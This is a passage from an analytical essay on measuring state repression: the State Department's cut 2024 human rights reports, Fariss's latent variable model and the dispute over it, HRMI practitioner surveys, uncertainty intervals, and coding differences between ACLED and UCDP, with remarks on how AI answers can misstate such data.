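In 2016, Richards published an objection to Clark and Sikkink that draws on a count of the reports' subsections. According to Park and colleagues, he argued that total word counts are not definitive evidence of bias in the scores. He is right about word counts, because a monitor can write more by repeating itself or to show its commitment to human rights. However, the classifier tests and the work on the hierarchy of rights examine what the reports contain, so the argument that standards have changed no longer depends on length. Whether these changes hide a worldwide improvement in human rights is a separate dispute.

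### The State Department cuts its reports

Fariss describes standards that become stricter, but a monitor can also narrow what it reports. The US State Department narrowed its human rights reports for 2024, which it released on August 12, 2025, more than five months after the legal deadline of February 25.

NPR found that the State Department had cut about two thirds of the content of its annual human rights reports, according to WBHM's *State Department slashes its annual reports on human rights*. The cuts varied by country. The report on Russia shrank by about 60%, from 101 pages to 41, as The Wall Street Journal's *State Department Issues Human-Rights Report Reflecting Trump Priorities* notes. The report on Israel shrank by more than 93%, from over 22,000 words to under 1,500, according to Bibbins Sedaca in *What to know about the State Department’s new Human Rights Reports*. Many country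 reports lost their references to the rights of women and LGBTQ+ people, as well as their dedicated discussions of fair trials, privacy and freedom of movement, as Axios' *State Department releases scaled-back human rights reports* (2025) describes.

The department had also lost much of the staff that worked on these reports. The Congressional Research Service reports that a reorganisation closed most offices in its human rights bureau, including most of the regional offices whose officers followed particular countries. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had earlier called the bureau "a platform for left-wing activists", according to the Washington Examiner's *State Department releases first human rights report after reshuffling*. With fewer specialists to question an embassy's draft, the department may miss more abuses even if nobody intends to hide them.

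The department said in its defence that it had "streamlined" the reports and brought them closer to what the law requires. Officials told The Wall Street Journal that they had not avoided describing violations by partners such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The reports still criticised widespread abuses in China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, according to Global News. Even Human Rights Watch (2025), which accused the department of whitewashing, accepted that the reports might meet the legal minimum.

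A shorter report isn't necessarily worse, and Bibbins Sedaca points out that earlier administrations also changed the length and format. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Country Reports on Human Rights Practices*, a former assistant secretary of state for human rights calls the new edition "a creditable effort" and argues that the reports had become unbalanced as they grew. But the same writer calls the El Salvador report "a whitewash" and thinks the administration's lack of interest in human rights is undermining the cause. Political pressure on these reports predates 2025. The writer was assistant secretary from 1982 to 1985, a period that includes the department's misleading report on Guatemala for 1982.

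The critics' most serious charge is that the department applied different standards to different countries. Global News reports that Amnesty International objected to "arbitrary omissions" that varied by country within sections the department had kept. The BBC's *New US rules say countries with diversity policies are infringing human rights* found that the edition reduced criticism of some US allies and increased criticism of perceived foes. Readers can still compare countries on the remaining topics if a monitor cuts the same topics everywhere, but not if the cuts depend on a government's relations with Washington.

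### Whether the scores moved

Political Terror Scale (PTS) grades offer a rough check on the physical integrity part of the reports. For 2024, State Department reports received Level 1, the best grade, far more often than those from Amnesty or Human Rights Watch. The cuts may not explain this gap, so the table below compares the 2024 grades with those for 2023, from the *2024 PTS Release* (2024), and with those for 2022. The averages are calculated from the published number of reports at each level, and a higher average means worse conditions.

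| Monitor | Level 1, 2022 | Level 1, 2023 | Level 1, 2024 | Average, 2022 | Average, 2023 | Average, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Department | 29.6% | 32.5% | 32.8% | 2.46 | 2.40 | 2.36 |
| Amnesty International | 21.7% | 19.5% | 20.9% | 2.68 | 2.67 | 2.65 |
| Human Rights Watch | 8.7% | 10.5% | 6.7% | 3.13 | 3.15 | 3.16 |

The gap existed before the cuts. The State Department's average improved by 0.04 of a level between 2023 and 2024, less than the 0.06 improvement the year before. Removing two thirds of the text therefore made almost no difference to the average grade. Most of the dropped topics were outside physical integrity, and a short report can still mention torture. The result fits Clark and Sikkink's finding that length had little effect on scores based on State Department reports.

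Coverage also affects the comparison. For 2024, coders graded 45 more State Department reports than Amnesty reports, because Amnesty International includes only places it monitored during the year. If all 45 additional places were at Level 1, the State Department's other 20 Level 1 grades would make up 13% of the remaining 153 reports, below Amnesty's 21%. That assumption is extreme, but it shows that coverage alone could explain the whole gap, so the gap is not evidence that the department is more lenient.

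A stable average also does not rule out favouritism by the department. If its assessments of ten friendly governments had each improved by one level and its assessments of ten hostile ones had each worsened by one level, the average would not have changed.

Testing for favouritism requires scores for the same country from two monitors in two years:

relative shift = (State 2024 − State 2023) − (Amnesty 2024 − Amnesty 2023)

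If the State Department grade for a country drops from 4 to 2 while the Amnesty grade stays at 4, the relative shift is −2. Amnesty's grades are a rough control for real changes in the country, so a large negative shift suggests that the department became more lenient. A shift of one level in a single country could easily be noise, given how many grades changed when new coders read old reports. It would be much stronger evidence if friendly governments mostly had negative shifts and hostile ones mostly had positive shifts.

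### El Salvador and the word "credible"

El Salvador has carried out mass arrests under emergency powers since 2022. The executive summary of the State Department's report on the country for 2024 contains the sentence "There were no credible reports of significant human rights abuses". WBHM notes that the report leaves out the poor prison conditions described in earlier editions. The same claim of no significant abuses appears in the summary for Hungary.

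Other local and international monitors had documented mass arbitrary detention, torture, enforced disappearances and sexual violence against women and girls in detention in El Salvador, according to Other News' *The Incredible Disappearing Human Rights Reports*, reprinted from The Intercept. Amnesty had described torture, overcrowded prisons and serious failings in the courts. Salvadoran monitors have continued to publish since then. In its report on 2025, the human rights observatory at the Central American University (UCA) denounced the consolidation of an authoritarian regime, according to Diario Co Latino's *Informe OUDH 2025 denuncia consolidación de régimen autoritario en El Salvador* (2026).

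Amnesty and the local groups describe specific abuses that they investigated in El Salvador, while the department asserts that there are no credible reports of significant abuses. One well-supported report of a significant abuse is enough to make that assertion false. A writer who partly defends the new edition calls the El Salvador report a whitewash, which counts for more than the same charge from a long-standing critic. If an AI model summarised all this as "sources disagree about human rights in El Salvador", that would be true but misleading, because it would leave out how the two sides' claims differ.

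The other monitors may still be wrong about particular cases, and Amnesty is not fully independent of the local groups because it relies on local information. The evidence supports a confident answer that serious abuses occurred, but it doesn't by itself establish how many people the authorities tortured.

The department has since narrowed what it accepts as credible. In November 2025 it sent staff a cable telling them not to use information from any non-government source that promotes policies at odds with presidential executive orders, including "racial justice", diversity programmes and "gender ideology". It declared such sources "not to be credible", according to Truthout, which cites Politico. The instruction became public in February 2026. Uzra Zeya, the head of Human Rights First, argues in Amnesty International USA's *Rights Groups Raise Alarm Over Reports of State Department’s Restriction*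 (2026) that the instruction means dismissing most credible human rights reporting from around the world.

Zeya's organisation and the others that protested have a stake in the rule because it could exclude their own work. But the wording of the cable supports their concern. Staff would have to judge a source by the policies it promotes, so they could exclude a carefully documented account of torture because the group that wrote it also campaigns for racial equality. If staff follow the rule, "no credible reports" could mean only that no approved source reported an abuse. The absence of abuses in the department's reports would then be much weaker evidence that a prison is safe.

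Also in November 2025, the department announced that its reports would treat more practices as human rights violations, including diversity-based hiring, state-funded abortion and the "mutilation of children", its term for gender-related medical treatment of minors. Tommy Pigott, a department spokesperson, told The Daily Signal that "new destructive ideologies have given safe harbor to human rights violations". The reports' scope had changed before. Sections on sexual orientation and gender identity first appeared under President Obama and shrank in Trump's first term, according to C-Fam's *New U.S. Human Rights Reports Classify State-Funded Abortion as Human Rights Violation*. The BBC, though, describes much of the reports' earlier focus as broadly similar under both parties.

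These additions should not affect PTS grades, because the codebook limits coders to physical violence and imprisonment by the state, but they could easily affect an AI answer. The answer has to name the conduct, because a model that writes "the State Department reports increasing human rights violations in Europe" might be describing hiring rules or abortion funding, while many readers would think of police violence.

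The State Department's reports were still disputed in late 2026. PBS News' *State Department reports downplay violence and corruption* (2026) reports that the department used "cherry-picked data, careful phrasing" and some inaccurate claims to give a misleading picture of countries that asylum seekers were fleeing, including El Salvador. A favourable State Department account of such a country is weak evidence unless monitors with their own access to witnesses reach the same conclusion.

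## Combining country scores into one estimate

Two indices of the same right in the same country can move in opposite directions. *Patterns of disagreement in indicators of state repression* (Cope, Crabtree and Fariss, 2019) compared CIRI's report-based grades with similar indicators from V-Dem's expert survey and found unexpectedly large disagreement, both between countries and over time. It advised researchers to think carefully before substituting one for the other. *Using practitioner surveys to measure human rights* (Clay, Bakker and colleagues, 2020) adds that for many countries the two sources are negatively correlated over time, so CIRI tends to show improvement when V-Dem shows decline. It also found no clear sign that the disagreement is smaller in recent years. An AI model could therefore cite a respected dataset to tell a user that torture in such a country has declined, or cite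 another to say that it has increased.

Different definitions explain some of these disagreements. V-Dem counts mistreatment as torture only if the victim is in custody and officials want to extract information or intimidate. Its indicator of political killing covers only killings meant to eliminate political opponents. The Human Rights Measurement Initiative (HRMI) counts any death caused by government action, except in armed combat, immediate self-defence or lawful executions. If a police officer kills a fleeing robbery suspect, the death affects HRMI's score but not V-Dem's. When Clay and colleagues compared the two surveys for 2018, the torture scores matched fairly well, but the killing scores matched only moderately, mostly because Brazil, Mexico and the United States did worse on HRMI's.

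Coarse grades can also cause disagreement. CIRI gives its worst torture grade, 0, to a country with 500 documented cases and to one with 5,000, so a government that cut torture from 5,000 cases to 500 would keep the same grade, while country experts might well raise their scores.

### Scores that share a source

Agreement between indices can mislead too, because many of them are based on the same reports. Fariss's 2014 model combines eight report-based scores, including CIRI, the PTS, a torture scale by the legal scholar Oona Hathaway, and the Ill-Treatment and Torture (ITT) data, which code Amnesty's allegations.

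| Score | Years in the model | Reports the coders read |
|---|---|---|
| CIRI: torture, killing, disappearance and political imprisonment (four scores) | 1981–2010 | Amnesty and State Department |
| PTS, Amnesty version | 1976–2010 | Amnesty |
| PTS, State Department version | 1976–2010 | State Department |
| Hathaway: torture | 1985–1999 | State Department |
| ITT: torture | 1995–2005 | Amnesty, including press releases and urgent appeals |

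All eight scores are based on reports by the same two monitors, so if both missed a secret prison, all eight would be too favourable. Expert surveys are only partly separate from these reports, since Clay and colleagues suspect that V-Dem's experts rely heavily on them.

Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose each of n scores has a typical error (a standard deviation) of 1, and any two of the errors have a correlation of r. Then:

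typical error of the average = √[(1 + (n − 1)r) / n]

With eight scores and unrelated errors, the average has a typical error of 0.35. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 because the coders read the same reports, the typical error is 0.75, and adding more scores with the same correlation cannot reduce it below 0.71. An answer that cites CIRI, the PTS and Hathaway's scale as three separate confirmations of torture in 1995 may therefore be relying on a single State Department report.

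### How the latent variable model works

A simple average would also ignore differences in scale, missing years and changes in monitors' standards. A latent variable model deals with these problems by treating every score as an imperfect sign of one quantity that nobody can observe, here a government's respect for physical integrity rights. Fariss calls it θ (theta) and gives it a separate value for each country i and year t. A higher θ means more respect.

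Each score, or indicator, then needs two kinds of numbers to connect it to θ. The cut points, written α, are the thresholds at which conduct tips from one grade to the next. The slope, written β, sets how sharply the chance of each grade changes as θ changes. The probability that a country receives grade k is:

P(y = k) = F(α_k − θβ) − F(α_(k−1) − θβ)

F is the logistic function, F(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. The second term is zero for the lowest grade, and the first term is 1 for the highest.

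If the lowest cut point is 0 and θ rises from 0 to 1, the chance of the worst grade falls from 50% to 27% with a slope of 1, but to 5% with a slope of 3. A grade with a steep slope therefore gives more precise information about which side of the cut point a country is on.

Before taking account of a year's scores, the model also assumes that a country's θ is close to its value the year before. This lets it estimate θ for years with few scores, though with more uncertainty. But a sudden change, such as a coup followed by mass arrests, may look more gradual in the estimates than it was.

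Earlier models of this kind held every cut point fixed, which amounts to assuming that monitors judged governments by the same standard in 1980 as in 2010. Fariss let the cut points of report-based scores move from year to year. Take CIRI's torture grade for a country with θ = 0 and β = 1, and suppose that both cut points rise by 1:

| CIRI torture grade | Cut points at −1 and 1.5 | Cut points at 0 and 2.5 |
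|---|---|---|
| 0 (frequent torture) | 27% | 50% |
| 1 (some torture) | 55% | 42% |
| 2 (no torture reported) | 18% | 8% |

The government behaves the same way in both columns, but its chance of a "frequent torture" grade nearly doubles because the standard has risen. θ would have to rise from 0 to 1 to bring that chance back to 27%. A country can therefore improve a good deal and still get the same grades.

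### What holds the scale in place

The formula depends only on the difference between α and θβ. If θ rose by 1 for every country and each cut point rose by its indicator's β, the predicted grades would be the same. So report-based scores with freely moving cut points can't show whether governments improved or monitors became stricter unless something else in the model stays fixed.

Fariss held the cut points constant over time for five event-based series, which record whether a government committed genocide, other mass killings or political executions in a given year. Killing on this scale is harder to hide than torture. Unlike monitors, the compilers revise their old records when new evidence emerges. If better access now makes a massacre more likely to be recorded than in 1960, massacres have declined more steeply than the records show, which would strengthen the case that human rights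 have improved.

The five series are a weaker anchor than their number suggests, though, because only one covers the years both before and after the end of the Cold War. That one is a record of genocide and political mass murder from the Political Instability Task Force. Three of the others end in the 1980s, and the fourth begins in 1989. Fariss's *Supplementary Appendix* describes a later version of the model that adds a series on mass killing from 1946 to 2015. It also holds constant the cut points for CIRI's political imprisonment grade and the ITT torture score, neither of which had shown a trend in the 2014 model.

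The 2014 model produced 9,267 estimates, each for one country in one year between 1949 and 2010. The world average hardly changes in recent years when all the cut points are fixed, but if the cut points for report-based scores can shift over time, it falls until the mid-1970s and then improves up to 2010.

Fariss compared the two versions using the deviance information criterion, which measures fit and penalises complexity, so a lower score is better. The version with moving cut points scored 53,706 and the fixed version 55,027. The article's text mistakenly calls this gap of 1,321 "several thousand", but statisticians have proposed treating a gap of more than 5 or 10 as substantial. The version with moving cut points also predicted the original data better, especially the records of mass killing.

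These tests are good evidence that the report-based grades and the record of mass killing diverged, but they don't show why. Monitors may have become stricter, or governments may have reduced mass killing more than they reduced torture.

The choice between the versions also affects other research. Several earlier studies found that countries that had ratified the UN Convention Against Torture respected these rights less than similar countries that had not. Fariss found the same negative relationship with the fixed version and a positive one with the moving version. The positive relationship is significant only at the 10% level, so it is weak evidence on its own, but the difference between the two results is much clearer. Neither result shows that ratification caused governments to respect these rights more or less. An AI model that repeats the older finding as settled is relying on scores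 calculated as if monitors' standards never changed.

### Whether human rights practices have improved

In *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?* (2018), David Cingranelli, one of CIRI's creators, and Mikhail Filippov tested where the upward trend comes from. They replaced all the indicators of lesser abuses, such as torture and political imprisonment, with random numbers and got the same upward trend. When they instead let all the indicators potentially have a similar effect on the estimates, they found no improvement.

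The method of drawing the random numbers made little difference. Cingranelli and Filippov's *Online Appendix for Are Human Rights Practices Improving?* describes one method that made every grade equally likely and another that kept each grade as frequent as it was in the real data. The trend improved each time.

They also extended the model to 2050, again using random numbers for the lesser abuses. If mass killings repeated their pattern from the 1980s, the world average stayed flat. If they repeated the pattern of 2001 to 2010, it rose strongly, even though mass killings then became no rarer after 2010. The exercise is artificial because real torture scores, unlike random numbers, would contain some information. But it suggests that the model's world average could keep rising for decades largely regardless of what happened in prisons.

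The random-number result undermines the use of the estimates to track change over time, but not their use to compare countries within a year. The cut points for the report-based scores can move every year, so those scores mostly help the model place countries relative to one another within a year. The indicators with fixed cut points determine how the world average moves between years. This is why replacing the torture grades with noise leaves the average trend much as it was. The same replacement would ruin a comparison of two countries that had no mass killings.

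Fariss (2019), in *Yes, Human Rights Practices Are Improving Over Time*, replied that Cingranelli and Filippov had misunderstood the standard of accountability, which concerns how monitors write their reports, not how academics code them. The reply uses further simulations and models to defend the conclusion that practices have improved. Its appendix also rejects the charge that the model "heavily weighted" mass killings. The slopes are the weights in such a model, and the fixed and moving versions treat the event-based series the same way. The two versions differ only in the cut points of the report-based scores.

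Fariss describes the mechanism correctly, but the critics are right about its effect on the trend. An indicator can determine the world average even if its slope is small, provided it is one of the few with fixed cut points.

A small example shows what the two sides really disagree about. Suppose the chance that a typical government commits a mass killing in a given year falls from 4.7% to 1.8% over thirty years, while its chance of a "frequent torture" grade stays at 27%. Two accounts fit these numbers equally well:

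| | One trait, moving standard | Two traits, fixed standard |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint from mass killing | rises from 0 to 1 | rises from 0 to 1 |
| Restraint from torture | rises from 0 to 1 | stays at 0 |
| Cut point for the worst torture grade | rises from −1 to 0 | stays at −1 |
| Chance of the worst torture grade | 27% throughout | 27% throughout |

The example sets both slopes at 1 and the cut point for mass killing at −3. In the first account, governments torture less and monitors have become stricter. In the second, governments no longer commit massacres but torture as much as before. Fariss's model supports the first account because it assumes that a single quantity lies behind both kinds of abuse, and that a given level of it goes with the same chance of mass killing in 1960 as in 2010. Anyone who accepts this assumption should accept the improvement, but without it, a fall in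 mass killing is little evidence about torture.

Some evidence supports treating different abuses as measures of a single quantity. Fariss cites earlier work that found the abuses CIRI grades tended to occur together between 1981 and 2006. But abuses that occur together in any one year can still decline at different speeds over fifty years. Concealment is another reason for doubt, since a government that fears exposure might switch from killing villagers in the open to torture that leaves no scars.

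The tests on the text of monitors' reports support Fariss more, since they indicate that the link between words and torture grades did change. They can't show that it changed as much as the model requires.

Fariss reports that the yearly averages of CIRI's grades for political imprisonment and disappearance, before any modelling, improved between 1981 and 2011, while the average for killing stayed flat. If monitors were also becoming stricter or better informed about imprisonment and disappearance, the real improvement was larger than the grades show.

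The answer to "Are human rights improving?" therefore depends on the type of abuse. Mass killing by governments became less frequent after the Cold War, and both sides' data show it. Political imprisonment and disappearances probably declined up to about 2011. It is still unclear whether torture declined worldwide, and an AI model shouldn't cite the rising average as proof that it did.

The estimates are also getting old. In May 2026 Our World in Data (2026) still showed a version that ends in 2019. K. Chad Clay writes in Columbia Gorge News that the underlying Human Rights Scores dataset has no update past 2021. The dataset can't support a claim that practices are improving now.

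Our World in Data's *Physical integrity rights score, 1946 to 2019* explains that a large positive score means abuses are rare relative to other countries and years. A score does not correspond to a number of victims.

Comparisons between countries also need care because Fariss's model uses the same cut points for every country in a given year. The cut points change from year to year, which corrects for monitors becoming stricter over time, but the model doesn't correct for monitors seeing more in Sweden than in a closed state.

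According to Columbia Gorge News, the United States never ranked above 109th of more than 190 countries on physical integrity in the dataset between 2010 and 2021. Some of the countries ranked above it may have hidden more abuses. Comparing the United States with other rich democracies is fairer, because monitors have reasonably good access to most of them. The United States came last or second to last in that group every year from 2003 to 2021.

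### Asking the people who monitor abuses

HRMI surveys practitioners because organisations leave some of what they know out of their public reports. They may lack space, worry about political consequences or doubt that publicity would help. Clay and colleagues expect practitioners to speak more freely in an anonymous survey.

HRMI finds survey respondents through trusted contacts, who then recommend others. It does not recruit academics, whose knowledge may come from the public reports, or staff of organisations that governments set up. For the 2019 survey, it invited 771 people in 19 countries and received 215 complete responses. The average was 11 per country, and the lowest was 6.

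In a typical question, respondents rate how often government agents committed torture or ill-treatment during the year, from 0 for "never" to 10 for "constantly". HRMI later reverses the scale, so that higher scores mean more respect. Respondents also choose which of 31 listed groups are at particular risk. More than half of respondents in Brazil, the United Kingdom and the United States said that people of particular races were especially likely to suffer torture or ill-treatment, which a national score alone would not show.

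People use such scales differently, and one person's 4 may be another's 7. HRMI therefore asks everyone to rate the same three imaginary countries, known as anchoring vignettes. Its model treats each rating as:

rating = a + b × true level + error

Here a is the respondent's tendency to give high or low ratings, and b is how far apart the respondent places good and bad records. Suppose the imaginary countries belong at 2, 5 and 8 on a common scale of respect. One respondent rates them 1, 4 and 7, and gives a real country a 4. Another respondent, in a different country, rates them 4, 7 and 10, and gives that country a 7. The first is one point too harsh and the second two points too generous, so both real countries belong at 5. HRMI's full model estimates these corrections together with their uncertainty, and it drops some responses from people who put the imaginary countries in the wrong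 order.

Clay and colleagues found that rating habits generally varied more among respondents within a country than between countries. The correction was therefore necessary, because a plain average of six people's ratings could depend a good deal on which six answered.

Human Rights Measurement Initiative's *About* (2025) lists nine civil and political rights for up to 52 countries. The survey now covers 62, still under a third of the world's countries, so "the worst score in the HRMI data" does not mean the worst in the world.

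The Human Rights Measurement Initiative's (HRMI) *Methodology* also labels scores of 8 to 10 as good, 6 to 8 as fair, 3.5 to 6 as bad and anything lower as very bad. The labels are partly relative. A government labeled "good" on a right respects it more than most others in the sample since 2017, but may still violate some people's rights. If an AI reports "good" as "no significant abuse", it makes a claim that HRMI does not.

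In the 2026 release, the United States' scores for 2025 worsened significantly on eight of the nine rights, according to Columbia Gorge News. The fall on freedom from forced disappearance was the largest HRMI had recorded for any country since 2017, and the fall on freedom from arbitrary or political arrest was the second largest. Experts linked the lower scores for detention, disappearance and torture to practices such as incommunicado detention and warrantless arrests by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and other immigration agencies.

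One reason for caution is that Clay helped to found HRMI and is describing its product. Another is that practitioners who oppose an administration might judge it more harshly. If American respondents had become harsher in general, they would also have marked down the imaginary countries, and the model would have corrected for it. The model can't correct for a change of attitude towards their own government alone. However, the respondents pointed to particular practices, which other evidence can confirm or refute. It also seems unlikely that the government became so much more open in 2025 that better information explains the fall in scores on eight rights.

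The claim that US practices worsened in 2025 is therefore fairly well supported. The record fall in the disappearance score doesn't show that people are more likely to disappear in the United States than in countries with lower scores or in countries that HRMI doesn't cover. It measures only how much the score changed, and a country that starts with a higher score has further to fall.

### What overlapping intervals allow

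The models from Fariss and the Human Rights Measurement Initiative (HRMI) both produce a credible interval for each estimate, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability, given the model and the data. HRMI's published figures for 2018 use 90% intervals, and HRMI's *Safety from the State* (2023) shows each score within an uncertainty band.

Some of these intervals are wide. On the scale that Clay and colleagues used for 2018, average estimates ranged from about −1 to 1.6, and their standard deviations ranged from about 0.01 to 0.5. A standard deviation of 0.5 gives a 90% interval 1.6 units wide, nearly two thirds of the distance between the best and worst averages, so a score that uncertain is close to useless on its own for ranking countries.

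Two countries can have overlapping intervals without being tied. Suppose Country A scores 6.1 on HRMI's scale, each country's estimate has a standard deviation of 0.6, and the errors are independent and normally distributed. Country A's 90% interval then runs from 5.1 to 7.1.

| Country B's score | Country B's 90% interval | Overlaps with A's? | Probability that A is really better |
|---|---|---|---|
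| 5.9 | 4.9–6.9 | Yes | 59% |
| 5.1 | 4.1–6.1 | Yes | 88% |
| 4.5 | 3.5–5.5 | Yes | 97% |
| 3.9 | 2.9–4.9 | No | 99.5% |

In the top row, Country A would be rated "fair" and Country B "bad" under HRMI's labels, although the probability that A is better is not much above 50%. In the third row, the intervals still overlap, but A is almost certainly better if the model is right. Overlap means that the true values could be equal or reversed, but it doesn't show how likely that is.

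The better method is to directly calculate the probability that one country is better than another. These models simulate thousands of plausible sets of scores. If Country A has the better score in 88% of the sets, the probability that it is better is 88%. Published charts and tables usually contain only the score and its interval, so an AI model working from them has to be less exact. It can safely say that two countries differ if their intervals are far apart, and it should describe countries with nearly identical intervals as too close to rank. For cases in between, "probably better" is often more accurate than "better" or "no difference".

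Comparing one country's scores across two years requires a different calculation, because the errors in the two scores are often correlated. If the same respondents are slightly too harsh in both years, the error mostly cancels when the scores are subtracted. With the same standard deviation of 0.6, a fall of 0.8 between two years is 83% likely to be real if the errors are independent, but 98% likely if their correlation is 0.8. The intervals around the two scores overlap heavily in both cases.

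Ranks hide all this. If twenty countries have nearly the same score, a tiny change can move one of them from 60th to 79th place. An AI model would be wrong to report such a drop as a serious decline in the government's conduct, since the drop is large only because scores in the middle of the table are so close together.

### Errors outside the interval

A credible interval reflects only the uncertainty included in its model. Fariss's fixed and moving versions each give an interval for the world average, but neither interval accounts for the possibility that the other version is right. A narrow interval around the rising average is therefore not evidence that the average should rise.

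Shared sources can also make the interval too narrow. The model assumes that two scores for the same country and year are related only through θ. If CIRI's coders and the PTS coders both relied on a report that left out a massacre, their errors would match, and the model would count the match as independent evidence. Fariss also estimated versions that relax this assumption and found the same overall pattern. This supports the world trend, but the interval for a particular country could still be too narrow.

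Surveys have a similar weakness. HRMI finds respondents through other respondents, so they may belong to the same networks and hear about the same cases. For some of the more closed countries, it also has to rely more on people living abroad. More answers from one network make the interval narrower without adding much new information. If a government runs a secret prison that none of twelve respondents has heard of, they may all agree that conditions have improved, and the interval around their mistaken estimate will be narrow.

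## Why event datasets disagree

Country scores don't include a death count, so people who want one usually turn to event datasets, which can differ enormously. For Mexico in 2021, ACLED recorded 6,739 civilian deaths and the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) recorded 28. UCDP counted more than twice as many violent deaths overall but classed hardly any of the dead as civilians. Its 28 civilians made up about 0.15% of the violent deaths it recorded in Mexico that year, which implies a total of more than 18,000. The same calculation for ACLED gives a little over 8,000.

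Much of this violence involved gangs, and Davies, Pettersson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Organized violence 1989–2024, and the challenges of identifying civilian victims* that organised crime often blurs the line between civilians and combatants. An AI model could accurately quote either figure as the number of civilians killed in Mexico, and readers would get very different impressions depending on which one it used.

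### One crackdown under two sets of rules

Imagine that a government cracks down on its opponents, with four incidents in one year:

- In March, police fire on a march whose leaders demand the president's resignation, and kill 9 people. A few marchers had thrown stones.
- In April, soldiers shoot unarmed villagers over three days. The army admits to 12 deaths, while the villagers report 20.
- In May, 11 detainees die under torture in police stations.
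- In June, a pro-government militia attacks a town. The only news report states that it killed "dozens".

Under the two projects' published rules, coders would probably record these deaths as follows:

| Incident | ACLED | UCDP |
|---|---|---|
| March | 9, in a riot | 9, as protest violence |
| Villagers | 12, by state forces | 12, by the government |
| Detainees | 11, by state forces | Excluded |
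| Militia attack | 12, by a political militia | 24, by the militia |
| Total | 44 | 45 |

The totals nearly match only because two differences happen to offset each other. ACLED includes the detainees, and UCDP counts "dozens" as a larger number than ACLED does. None of UCDP's 45 deaths would appear in its annual lists, because these incidents fall below each list's minimum.

Whether anyone threw stones affects how both datasets record the event. If a peaceful protest turns violent, ACLED records a single riot for that day. It marks an event as targeting civilians only if civilians were the main or only target, and it doesn't count rioters as civilians. The 9 deaths would therefore count towards the country's total but not towards its deaths from attacks on civilians, which would be 23 for state forces. If nobody had thrown anything, ACLED would have recorded "excessive force against protesters"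 and that figure would be 32.

UCDP has a separate dataset for protests in which some demonstrators use force. The *UCDP Violent Political Protest (VPP) Dataset Codebook* (Allansson, Schaftenaar and Svensson, 2020) classifies a whole group as armed if one member throws a stone, although coders separate armed from unarmed groups where reports are detailed enough. If accounts conflict, coders generally treat the protesters as armed unless they find an independent report that the protesters were unarmed. A police claim of stone-throwing can therefore remove nine deaths from the government's total for attacks on civilians. If the marchers had demanded only cheaper food, the protest dataset would exclude the deaths too, because it covers only protests over who governs or who controls a territory.

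Unlike UCDP, ACLED also records abuses that kill nobody, including beatings, torture, sexual violence and forced disappearances. If police made 40 protesters disappear and no one knew what had happened to them, ACLED could record the disappearances with zero deaths, while UCDP would record nothing. ACLED also lists politically significant mass arrests, but warns that the way it collects them doesn't allow comparison between countries.

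### Who counts as the state

The answer to a question about what "the government" did depends on which armed groups count as part of it. ACLED doesn't count pro-government militias with indirect links to the state as state forces. It usually puts unidentified gunmen in the militia category too, although it notes that some groups hide their identity to kill with impunity. A search of ACLED for killings by state forces would miss the June attack even if the president had ordered it, but Political Terror Scale coders would count the attack if the militia acted for the state or with its consent.

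UCDP would also attribute the June deaths to the militia, if the militia has a name. When coders aren't sure who was involved in a killing, they include it only in UCDP's high estimate (Pettersson 2026, *UCDP One-sided Violence Codebook*). A government that sends masked men without uniforms can therefore keep its own figure down in both datasets.

In a divided country, the two projects may count different parties as the government. UCDP treats whichever party controls the capital as the government. ACLED looks at who exercises authority in practice, and it has recorded competing state forces in Libya since 2014 and in Yemen since 2015. ACLED also classifies a country's soldiers as "external forces" when they operate abroad, so a user who selects only "state forces" will miss the people those soldiers kill there.

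The datasets also differ on who counts as a civilian. UCDP treats members of parliament and other officials as representatives of the government, not civilians. If soldiers assassinated an opposition member of parliament, UCDP wouldn't count the death as violence against civilians. ACLED may treat even an off-duty soldier as a civilian if attackers find the soldier unarmed at home.

### How hundreds of deaths can score zero

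UCDP calls the deliberate killing of civilians "one-sided violence". Under the current rules, which Pettersson compiled for data up to 2025, an actor enters the annual dataset only if it kills at least 25 civilians in a calendar year. UCDP codes anything below that as "absence of one-sided violence". It also excludes a government's extrajudicial killings of people in its custody, meaning in a prison or another government facility.

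Suppose a government's forces kill 24 people in the streets and 50 prisoners every year. Over ten years they kill 740 people, but the annual dataset never has an entry for that government. Killings can also be left out because they span two calendar years. If soldiers kill 20 people in November and December and another 20 in January and February, neither year reaches 25 deaths.

The June attack falls one death short of the threshold because UCDP counts "dozens" as 24. UCDP staff would probably look further, since the *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook* (Högbladh, 2026) describes extra searches for cases that are a few deaths short. Those searches should make narrow misses less common, but they can't help with deaths in prison, which UCDP doesn't count however many sources confirm them.

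UCDP's event dataset includes attacks on civilians that killed as few as one person, but only if the government responsible reached the annual threshold of 25 deaths in at least one year since 1989. If our government had massacred 30 villagers in 1994, the dataset would include this year's 12 deaths, but it would omit them if the government had never reached the threshold.

UCDP also publishes a table of deaths by country and year, built from the event data, which shows a zero wherever those data have no deaths. That zero could mean that there was no organised killing, or that the killing was too small to be included, happened in custody or never reached the news. An AI model that answers "the government killed nobody" because of the zero ignores the possibility that the dataset left killings out.

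The threshold suits the project's purpose, though not a question about police stations. Högbladh writes that the project aims to provide a tool for comparing patterns across the world, not the most complete picture of any one conflict. A minimum helps with such comparisons because, in countries where few reporters work, coders are more likely to find large massacres than single killings.

### Which reports the coders read

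UCDP's coders start by searching global news each month for words such as "kill", "massacre" and "wounded". The most frequent sources are Reuters, Agence France Presse, Associated Press, the Chinese state agency Xinhua and BBC Monitoring, which translates local news. The coders then consult local media, human rights organisations, UN reports and specialists. ACLED covers thousands of sources in more than 75 languages and also takes data from local partners, some of which it keeps anonymous for their safety.

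The main sources listed for UCDP's latest update differ widely by country. For Brazil, Högbladh names 40 local outlets in addition to the international ones. For China and North Korea, the list contains news agencies, a few regional outlets and general monitors such as Amnesty International, but no specialist sources for either country. This probably reflects where independent local media exist more than UCDP's choices. The probability of detecting an event still differs between the countries, so equal counts for Brazil and China would not mean equal levels of violence.

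The projects also handle vague reports differently. Suppose a government shuts down the internet and a doctors' group announces that 300 people have died "across the country". UCDP can record an event for which only the country is known. ACLED's researchers normally investigate such a toll until they can break it into specific incidents, instead of recording it as one countrywide event. They make some exceptions, such as in Sudan, where ACLED has sometimes divided a well-documented toll among related events. The number of deaths listed for a particular village there may therefore be a share that a researcher assigned.

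### When several reports describe one killing

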